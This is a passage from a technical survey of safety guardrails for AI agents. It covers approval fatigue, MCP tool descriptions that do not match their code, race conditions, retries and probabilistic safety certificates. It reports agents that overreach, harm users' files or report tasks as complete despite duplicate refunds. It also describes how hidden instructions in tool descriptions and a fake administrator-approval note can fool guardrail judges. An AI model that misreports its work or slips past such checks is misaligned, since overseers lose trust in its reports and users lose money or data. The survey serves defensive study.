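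Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less uniform error. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulator, but only 39% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five runs.

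Part of the first gap comes from how the tasks were selected. Tasks that fail five times in a row are often unlucky as well as hard, so some improvement is likely with any new user. Overall the difference was small. The selection fixed the agent's average success rate with simulated users at 50%, and with Americans it was 45%. But the agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the figures were 52% and 33%. Changing only the model that played the user also moved the agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks from 67% to 76%.

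Simulated users don't reliably follow their own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, and in nearly a quarter of the runs that counted as successes, the simulated user broke its instructions. The benchmark tests whether simulated users follow instructions, not how realistic they are. The people in the other two studies were also acting from a script, with none of their own money at stake, so real customers could differ from the simulators even more.

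The difference between simulated and real users hardly matters for a hard limit, which blocks the same calls whoever is asking. But it could make task-completion figures unreliable, including those from the guardrail tests by Hong and colleagues, in which a language model also played the user. It could also affect rules that wait for a particular answer. A cooperative simulator will say the exact word "compensation" when the airline's agent asks for it, but an angry passenger may not.

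### Other people's interests

Most permission systems check what one user wants, but an agent's actions often affect someone else. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A shop faces the same difficulty when someone asks for a refund on a gift they received. Paying the recipient gives away the buyer's money, but paying the buyer reveals that the gift was returned.

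An agent can cause harm even when nobody is hostile. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because its user has a medical appointment, then emails a colleague about the change and names the appointment in the subject line. The user had agreed to move the meeting but not to disclose the appointment, and a permission to send email allows messages with or without that detail.

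Doshi and colleagues respond with four kinds of rule. Some flows of information are always forbidden, such as putting private details into an email. Some steps are compulsory, such as telling every attendee about a change. Others are always allowed. The agent asks the user about anything else only when a real loss is possible. These rules work only if each piece of data is correctly labelled by how private it is and someone has thought of the colleague in advance. For shared property, the guardrail can instead require the owner's approval, which works if there is one owner and the records name the right one. A single rule does not always suit every user. In Michael and Roesner's example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines frustrates a user who books through a specialist travel service and gives too much freedom to a user who never wants the details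 shared.

### What an approval is worth

Many of these replies end by asking a person for approval. The shop's own rule requires it for refunds above $50, and the FORGE policy in the previous section lets a tainted refund through once somebody has approved it. In both cases, the refund goes through even if the person approves it without thinking.

Suppose that 1 request in 200 is harmful and that a tired clerk accepts 95% of everything, whatever it says. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are harmful, and the clerk accepts 47.5 of them on average along with 9,452.5 harmless ones. So 95% of the harmful requests pass. Of the 9,500 approved requests, 0.5% are harmful, which is the same share as before anyone looked. The general rule is

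odds(harmful, given approval) = odds(harmful) × P(approve | harmful) / P(approve | harmless)

where P(approve | harmful) is the probability that the clerk approves a request if it is harmful. For this clerk the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the approval carries no information. All the clerk does is turn away one request in twenty at random.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is like this. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts (an earlier post gave 93%). But a careful reviewer who rejected all 50 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to some things. This is only suggestive, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

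The key measure is how often people catch requests known to be dangerous. In Anthropic's controlled study, paid testers caught 13.6% of them on average, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If real users let through 86.4% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones, the fraction in the formula is 0.89, and review lowers the share of harmful requests from 0.50% to 0.45%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from testers in an artificial environment with results from users working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

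*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this conclusion. In the study, 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, only 8.6% of those who had seen a single warning at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20% for those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25% for those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the ranking of the warnings is less certain than the finding that all three rates were low. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than others, but the counts are small. With the single warning, about five of the 69 with expertise answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with about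 eleven of the 114 others.

### Clearer prompts, fewer prompts and second reviewers

People approve harmful requests partly because the approval prompt doesn't show the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, but the file contains raw invoice data that the agent copied several steps earlier.

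They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
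| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the effect may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For harm that depended on several linked steps, the last two prompts did equally badly, with people approving 7 of 30 requests under each.

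If harm were rare, with 50 harmful requests in 10,000, and the rates in the table still held, the best prompt would let through about 12 harmful requests and the worst about 28. But people using the best prompt would also refuse about 1,410 harmless requests, about 580 more than with the worst, and would spend twice as long on each decision. The rates probably wouldn't hold, though. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when people seldom see a harmful request, and a clearer prompt relies on readers still expecting to find one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should at least show whether the user can undo the action. A hurried reader would then know where to slow down.

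Another response is to ask less often, which assumes that people will review the remaining requests more carefully. That assumption failed in Yan's study, which compared three groups. The first was asked to approve every action. The second saw only the actions that a language model referred to them. The third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second.

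The standing rules decided little in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The comparison has weaknesses. People in the third group saw an action only if their own rules sent it to them, Yan added participants to that group after the random assignment, and a session of 18 actions in about ten minutes is too short to test fatigue. Overreach is also not the same as harm, as the call to the airport shows. Still, the study does not support the idea that fewer prompts lead to closer reading.

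Software could instead learn a user's preferences from past approvals, as one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey does. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned from a tired clerk's approvals would then approve actions the clerk may not want.

A second approver helps only if the two people miss different things. Two approvers who each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands would together miss 75% if their mistakes were independent. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers would have caught about 16 of those if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught six. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands. Two approvers who read the same short description under the same deadline may overlap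 just as much.

Rules can make decisions instead of people when the facts are clear. Hossain and colleagues also used their tracking software as a gate that blocked harmful actions without asking anybody. They tested it with two small open models as agents, using 120 attack runs for each. The number of runs that did harm fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each completed only four fewer harmless tasks. But the gate needs a complete and trustworthy record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the gate blocked every uncertain case, agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks. Yan's rules similarly depended on labels. If a language model had sorted tools into categories by their descriptions, 14% of the tools in a forbidden category would have escaped a "never" rule.

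### Settings that users switch off

Permission prompts don't protect users who have turned them off. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By the summer of 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python, which can then run any other command.

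Users approve agents' actions automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That can work for file edits, but it is too late once a refund has gone out.

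*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do; some reports fall in both groups. Every report describes harm, so the counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, but the reports do show that people knowingly accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

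Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, starting in August 2026. Auto mode ignores the user's broadest permission rules. In a sample of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in users and their tasks.

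Auto mode still returns some decisions to the user. If the agent makes no progress after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, so the user gets the prompts just when the agent has been trying actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous. Auto mode should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An organisation can fix the mode for all its staff, which assumes that the person in a hurry doesn't control the setting, but in a small shop they may. A monthly cap on refunds at the payment provider would stay in force regardless of the agent's settings, provided that raising it takes more than a click.

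## Which assumptions about tools and services fail?

A refund cap at the payment provider works only if the provider enforces it, and the shop can't inspect the provider's software. Much the same is true of every tool the agent calls. When the guardrail lets a refund through, it assumes that the refund tool does what its description promises and has no other effects. It also assumes that nobody has changed the tool since the shop reviewed it, that the order data is true, and that nothing relevant happens between the check and the payment. Finally, it assumes that a tool that is safe on its own stays safe when the agent uses it with other tools.

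### How a tool describes itself

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's software, called the client, requests a list of them. Each entry has a name, a format for the arguments and usually a description in ordinary language. The language model chooses a tool by reading these entries, without seeing the tool's code.

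An entry can also carry annotations, which are hints that software can read. There are four about behaviour:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | true |

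The defaults are pessimistic, so a client should assume a tool without annotations might delete data. A client might skip the permission prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it lets each client decide which servers to trust. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the maintainers acknowledge that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. With such a client, a shop that installs a payment server in effect vouches for everything the server declares.

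Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the design how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers answer that such hints can improve prompts and inform a policy, but a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files. Guarantees should come from network controls or a sandbox.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. About 11% had no description. For the other 17,030, they prompted a language model once to confirm that the description matched the code and once to look for a mismatch, then used a third prompt if the two results disagreed. The model flagged 1,907 tools as mismatched, 11% of those it examined, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

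The most common fault was a tool description that included something the code didn't do. One tool for placing orders on a trading exchange was described as asking the user to approve each order, but its code placed orders without asking. A shop that relied on a similar description to require approval for refunds above $50 would have no approval step.

In about a quarter of the flagged cases, the main problem was a side effect that the description left out. Some tools had both faults. One was supposed to convert a PDF on the user's machine but uploaded the file to an outside service.

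The true rate is probably somewhat lower than 11%. In a test on 400 real tools with known answers, the method caught 192 of the 197 mismatched tools but also flagged eight of the 203 others. At those error rates, about a third of the 1,907 flagged tools would be false alarms and the true rate would be nearer 8%, which is still a lot of tools for a guardrail that relies on tool descriptions.

Most of these mismatches can arise without an attacker. Shi and colleagues point to vague writing and to code that developers changed without updating the description. The evidence on deliberate deception is less consistent. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study that found tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description) in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan scanned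 14,353 servers and found no tool poisoning, but the scanner looked for known wording and would have missed disguised instructions.

Registries could require a check of each tool's description against its code before publishing the tool. This check needs the source code, which Kraishan couldn't obtain for a third of the servers in the official registry. It also assumes that the server runs the published code.

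### Changes after the review

Kraishan mainly studied how servers change. The census covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900, 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, and 41% had changed something while every identifier stayed the same. Many of these changes must be harmless, because rewording a description counts as a change and 36% of servers had done that.

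The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. At least half of the servers that changed in any way did so on the day of their first release, so a review could be out of date the same day.

The census understates the problem in one respect, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A refund tool could start accepting a new "send to another card" argument, and the registry would not show the change. Under the protocol, a server can change its list of tools and should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, but it isn't required to. In March 2026, *MCP-38* (2026) reported that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

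One repair is pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved definition and stops if the definition no longer matches. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which the provider signs each definition, nobody can alter a published version, and any functional change requires a new signature and a new approval. The drawback is more interruptions. If half of the servers with several versions change their definitions, somebody has to review many changes, which invites approval fatigue.

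Pinning a definition also assumes that a tool's behaviour changes only when its definition does. *ETDI* (2025), which proposed the signing scheme, gives the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later changes the code on its own server. If the description stayed the same, its fingerprint would still match. A client can pin the code of a tool that runs on the user's machine, but not that of a remote payment service. APEX's tool registry has the same limit because it relies on what was recorded about each tool before the task began.

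### Answers that are false or late

The refund check relies on `already_refunded(o)`, a value returned by a service. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes five reported faults in which a tool logged an operation as successful although it hadn't had the intended effect. If the shop's refund tool did this, the record would show an $80 refund that the customer hadn't received.

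An MCP server can declare the format of its results, and the client can check them against that format. This check catches an amount that isn't a number but misses a wrong amount, such as $0 when the true amount is $80.

An answer can also be out of date. Many services read from a copy of their data that lags behind the original. If the shop's refund total is two minutes behind, a customer who gets a full refund and asks for another a minute later will pass the check.

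### Between the check and the payment

Even information that was current when checked can be out of date by the time a refund is paid. Suppose a customer opens two chats about the same $80 order. Each chat sends a refund request to a different clerk, and both clerks approve because the order shows no refund when they check.

| Step | First chat | Second chat | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "not yet refunded" | | $0 |
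| 2 | | Reads "not yet refunded" | $0 |
| 3 | Passes the check and pays $80 | | $80 |
| 4 | | Pays $80 on the strength of step 2 | $160 |

Both checks were correct when they ran. Each confirmed that the refund would keep the total within the order's price, but the shop needed that to be true when the payment was made. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It is an old problem, and agents make it worse because a model may take seconds to choose its next call and a clerk may take hours to approve one.

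Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark that need at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 of them contained a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. This count measures how often the opportunity arises, but not how often the data would change or anyone would exploit it.

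The three repairs had mixed results. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference answers and 14% in the agent's own plans. Joining two tools into one worked better, because it removed the model's processing time between the check and the action. With all three repairs in place, that gap fell from an average of 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

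A customer who sends two requests at the same instant could still hit the 0.08-second gap, unless the joined tool also makes the second request wait for the first.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested checks that run inside the database to close the gap. They set up 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and had another program change the data at the worst possible moment. Some of the changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless.

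| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if this record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Test the safety conditions again as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

A separate check was no better than no check when the change fell in the gap. The 45.5% figure reflects the design, since about that share of trials contained a harmful change, and doesn't estimate how often agents fail in use.

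Blocking on any change is safe but clumsy. If the warehouse adds a delivery note to the order, the record has changed and the guard stops a perfectly good refund. The last guard in the table avoids this, and the shop could write it as a single database command:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE id = 2077 AND refunded + 80 <= price
```

The database tests the condition and updates the total in one step. The first chat raises the total to $80. The second would raise it to $160, which exceeds the price, so the command changes nothing and the guardrail blocks the refund.

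This guard checks only the conditions written into it. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards outside those conditions, and the guard stopped none of them. If a fraud team keeps its list of suspended accounts in another system, the command above doesn't check that list.

Databases can enforce this in other ways, such as a serializable transaction, which gives simultaneous operations the same result as if they had run one after the other. In the forced races, it was as safe as the combined check and write and completed as many operations, but it had to retry whenever the other program changed the record. Its median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the combined check and write, which hardly matters when the model takes seconds to respond.

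A lock makes everyone else wait until the operation is finished. A wait of a fraction of a second is fine, but if the shop locked the order while a clerk considered the refund, nobody could update the delivery address until the clerk decided. The lock therefore has to cover only the final check and write. It also has no effect on a program that keeps its data somewhere else.

In the same experiments, the guard that blocks when a record has changed compares version numbers. In one variant, the model had to supply the version number it had seen. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its proposals, and about 15% of all decisions with it ended in an unsafe write. When ordinary software stored the number instead, there were no unsafe writes. The check was sound, but it depended on a value the model supplied, as with the customer number in the airline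 benchmark.

### Retries

The database command protects the shop's record, but the payment provider holds the money. The shop has to record the refund and then ask the provider to pay it. If the provider doesn't answer, the request may have been lost or delayed, or the provider may have paid but its reply was lost.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 tests of such failures with nine recent models and six simulated services. When only the reply was missing, the strongest models nearly always checked the records before retrying and duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the original request was still pending, it did not yet appear in the records, and the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. This rose to 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing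 the task, so a shop could not rely on the agent to notice the duplicate.

Better models won't fix the case of a request in flight, as Li proves with a short argument. Suppose a refund request times out at time *t*₀, and consider two possibilities. In one, the request is lost for good. In the other, the provider will carry it out after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the refund in the first case must send a second request by some time *t*₀ + *T*. Let λ be the time that a completed refund takes to appear in the records. If

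δ > T + λ

then everything the agent can observe before it sends the second request is the same in both cases. It therefore sends the second request in both, and in the second case the customer gets two refunds.

Waiting helps only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, and few do. The usual fix is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The provider carries out at most one request with a given key and answers the others with the original result. Offering keys on every operation cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. When software attached the keys instead, 99% of runs did everything exactly once.

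Using keys assumes that the provider honours them and that the same key always means the same intention. The two chats about the $80 order would produce two keys, so the shop also needs the database condition to stop the second refund.

A broader key can instead block legitimate refunds. If the shop used one key per order and amount, a customer owed $20 for each of two broken cups could get only one refund, because the provider would treat the second as a retry and return the first result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its key from the agent, the action, its details and a time interval. That would allow the second $20 refund in a later interval, but if the software recomputed the key for a late retry, the retry would also get a new key and could pay the customer twice.

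Some tools are safe to repeat without an idempotency key, and `idempotentHint` declares this. If a tool is wrongly marked as safe to repeat, a client that retries because of the hint will cause duplicates.

Retries also complicate approvals. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes an agent that had a customer's confirmation to book a flight. The first booking call failed because of a formatting error, but it still used up the confirmation. When the agent corrected the error and tried again, the guardrail blocked the call, and the agent passed the customer to a human. The block was inconvenient but useful, because an agent that changes a call before retrying can drift away from what the customer agreed to. With a key, the shop could let one approval cover identical retries, because at most one of them can result in a payment.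 A changed call would still need a new approval.

### Tools that are safe alone

The remaining assumption can fail even when every tool works as described. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), of Brown University, give an example with two ordinary requests. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The settings file contains a private key to a cloud service, so the file tool copies the key into the project and the Git tool publishes it. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

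The danger comes from combining the two tools, so no hint on either one could have described it. The MCP maintainers illustrate this with what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out. Since users often combine tools from several servers, the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session.

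A client could refuse to combine all three if it had reliable labels for each tool. But the shop's refund agent then couldn't do its job, which requires all three because it reads order records, reads customers' messages and sends them emails. The shop could instead have code set the recipient to the address on the order, as long as no other tool lets a customer change that address in the same chat.

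Adam and colleagues start from what a tool's code can do, not from its description. Their system has three parts.

First, a program analyses the tool's source code without running it. It traces each input to every place where the code accesses files or the network, and summarises the result in a "synopsis". They tested this on a tool described only as writing content to a file, after adding a hidden feature that reported usage statistics. In the synopsis, the path and the content each lead to a file write, as described. The hidden feature sent out the content's length, so the synopsis also shows the content leading to a network write, which exposes the feature.

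Because the analysis has to cover every possible input, it can't distinguish a write to the project folder from a write to the system's password file. The second part addresses this by having the tool's developer wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file or web address against a policy sent with the call. The analysis then confirms that every operation has a wrapper and that no code can alter the policy before the check.

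Third, the client compares the synopsis with the policy before each call. Once the project contains a secret, the policy can either hide the settings file from the Git tool, which then publishes everything else, or block network access.

The researchers replayed recorded sessions of three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Their system made the right decision in all six. The code analysis without the sandboxes got five right and wrongly blocked a file change that the user wanted. A single fixed sandbox around the whole server got three right, the same as no protection. The designers chose the six cases themselves, so the results show that the method can work but are weak evidence of how often it would.

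The tests also supplied the policy. The system could protect the secret in the settings file only after someone or something had identified it. Developers would have to rewrite their tools to add the sandboxes, and special hardware would have to prove that a remote server runs the code that the program analysed. The prototype handles only Rust. Many tools are written in Python and JavaScript, for which the same analysis is harder and would reject more harmless calls.

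The analysis also stops where the tool hands work to another system, such as a database or a web service. For the shop, a synopsis of the refund tool would show that it sends data to the payment provider's address, but not whether it pays a refund twice.

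## What does a probabilistic guarantee assume about future use?

If the shop can't prove that the payment provider pays each refund only once, it can still test how often refunds go wrong. It can also test how often a learned guardrail gives wrong verdicts, since nobody can prove them all correct. The result is a probabilistic guarantee, such as "at least 99.9% of sessions end without a wrong refund". That guarantee applies to next month only if next month's sessions are similar to the ones the shop tested.

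### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the shop runs 3,000 test sessions, chosen at random and independent of one another, and none ends in a wrong refund. If the true failure rate were *f*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the shop can rule out any *f* for which that chance is below 5%. The largest rate it can't rule out is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

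or about 0.1%. This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, use to bound a tool's failure rate. A shop with 100,000 sessions a year could pass this test and still make about 100 wrong refunds.

The bound doesn't hold against an attacker who chooses the session. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains wording that makes the agent issue a wrong refund. The 3,000 tests would miss it 74% of the time, and a failure rate of 0.01% is well within the bound. But an attacker who finds the wording can use it in every session and make the guardrail fail every time.

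The failure rate can also rise without an attacker. Suppose the agent makes mistakes only with returned gifts, in 5% of those sessions, and gifts made up 1% of the test. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and there is about a one in five chance that all 30 gift sessions in the test go well. In January, gifts make up 20% of sessions, so the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the bound, though nobody has changed the agent or the guardrail. Statisticians call this kind of change in the mix of sessions distribution shift.

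*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that judge whether text is safe. The certificate holds only while there is no change to the model that writes the text, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of user prompts. The test prompts may include attacks, but the certificate then covers only that mix of attacks. If the shop moves its agent to a newer model, it needs a new certificate.

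### Noticing and repairing a shift

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how much a change in the mix of requests harms systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the answers it gave were correct. Adjusting the system to the new mix raised its accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

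A shift is harder to repair when the requests look the same but the right answers change. This would happen if the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30, because customers would still write the same messages. After a mild shift of this kind, recalibrating on new labelled data restored accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. When the shift was twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring detected an even smaller shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

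Drastic shifts in the data are easier to notice. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses a method that gives a set of possible answers for each input and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee failed when the test data came from a different source than the calibration data. But in all 12 such tests, the method returned an empty set for at least 96% of inputs, which should rarely happen with data like the calibration data. An operator could therefore have noticed the problem without knowing any of the right answers.

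### Attacks and refusals

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) derives a certificate for a guardrail that judges each call before it runs. Suppose a session has *H* calls and the shop accepts that a share δ of all sessions may be unsafe. The shop collects examples of harmful calls and sets the guardrail strictly enough to miss at most δ/*H* of them. The chances of a miss over *H* calls then add up to at most δ.

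This certificate assumes that harmful calls in use are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that swapping them would not change the statistics. Meeting its target can also require blocking many harmless instructions. With a 5% target, all 23 judge models that Ray tested had to block everything. With a 10% target, one of the better judges missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

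An attacker who can alter the text the judge reads breaks the assumption. If the alteration raises the chance of a miss on each call by up to η, the bound on unsafe sessions rises from δ to δ + Hη. When Ray inserted a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of harmful instructions missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. In a ten-call session, an increase of 20 percentage points per call would push the bound above 100%, and the certificate would no longer guarantee anything.

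The guardrail also changes the sessions. An agent that gets a refusal will try something else, so sessions recorded without a guardrail don't show how the agent behaves with one. In 389 paired runs, one lenient guardrail stopped 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when it was on. Some of those 22 may be due to ordinary variation between runs. Even so, the shop should run its 3,000 tests with the guardrail on.

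### A chain of three layers

A session can go wrong in several places, so an overall guarantee has to combine several probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks, in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In its example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and leave resting residents alone.

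| Layer | Information | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the user's role and the policies | The request is authorised | The plan fits the request and the policies |
| Operational | Also sensor data and an estimate of the state of the world | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only in conditions its certificate covers |
| Functional | Also the robot's movements as they happen | The operational layer's guarantee holds | No collisions or excessive force, and a safe stop if something goes wrong |

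The user layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks a visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

A system's operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, is the set of conditions for which developers have certified it. For the robot, these conditions include the building's layout, working sensors, the time of day, who may authorise what, and social rules such as privacy. Outside the domain, the later guarantees do not apply, even if the robot could physically do the job. The refund agent's domain might be domestic card orders, with an up-to-date order database and a clerk on duty. If the shop started selling gift cards, refunds on them would fall outside that domain.

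Let *U*, *O* and *F* mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

This is the chain rule, and it doesn't require the layers to fail independently. If each of the three factors is 0.99, the product is 0.970. The last two factors describe how well a layer works when the earlier ones have succeeded, which can be hard to measure. If the operator knows only that each layer's guarantee holds in 99% of all sessions, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, so all three hold with probability at least 0.97. This is the Fréchet bound.

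Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds the rate at which each pair of layers fails together to the Fréchet bound. They call the result a lower bound, but it can be too high. In their robot example it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826 from the same figures. Their formula overshoots because it counts sessions in which all three layers fail as safe, subtracting each one three times and adding it back three times. Such sessions are to be expected if all three layers rely on the same language model.

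The user layer's assumption has no layer beneath it to guarantee it. Suppose the 0.99 figures come from tests with authorised requests, but only 90% of real requests are authorised. The guaranteed share of safe sessions is then

0.9 × 0.970 = 0.873

Out of 1,000 sessions, 100 have no guarantee and about 27 of the others may fail. Some of the 100 may turn out to be harmless, but even perfect layers could not guarantee safety in more than 90% of sessions.

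Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative figures and acknowledge that standard statistics don't apply directly, because each step in a session depends on the ones before. They would like contracts in which a small breach of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. That requires a way to measure how different two behaviours are, and we lack one for language. For example, "Refund order 1042" and "refund order 1024" differ by two swapped digits, but they may refund different customers.

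### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that a design needs at least three separately certified layers, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The robot's intentions need checking before it acts, because it can't undo physical actions. The state of the world can't be confirmed until the sensors report it, and the safety of a movement can't be confirmed until the robot is moving. A design with two layers must therefore skip a check or make it too early. If it does make all three checks at the right times, they count it as a three-layer design with a hidden boundary.

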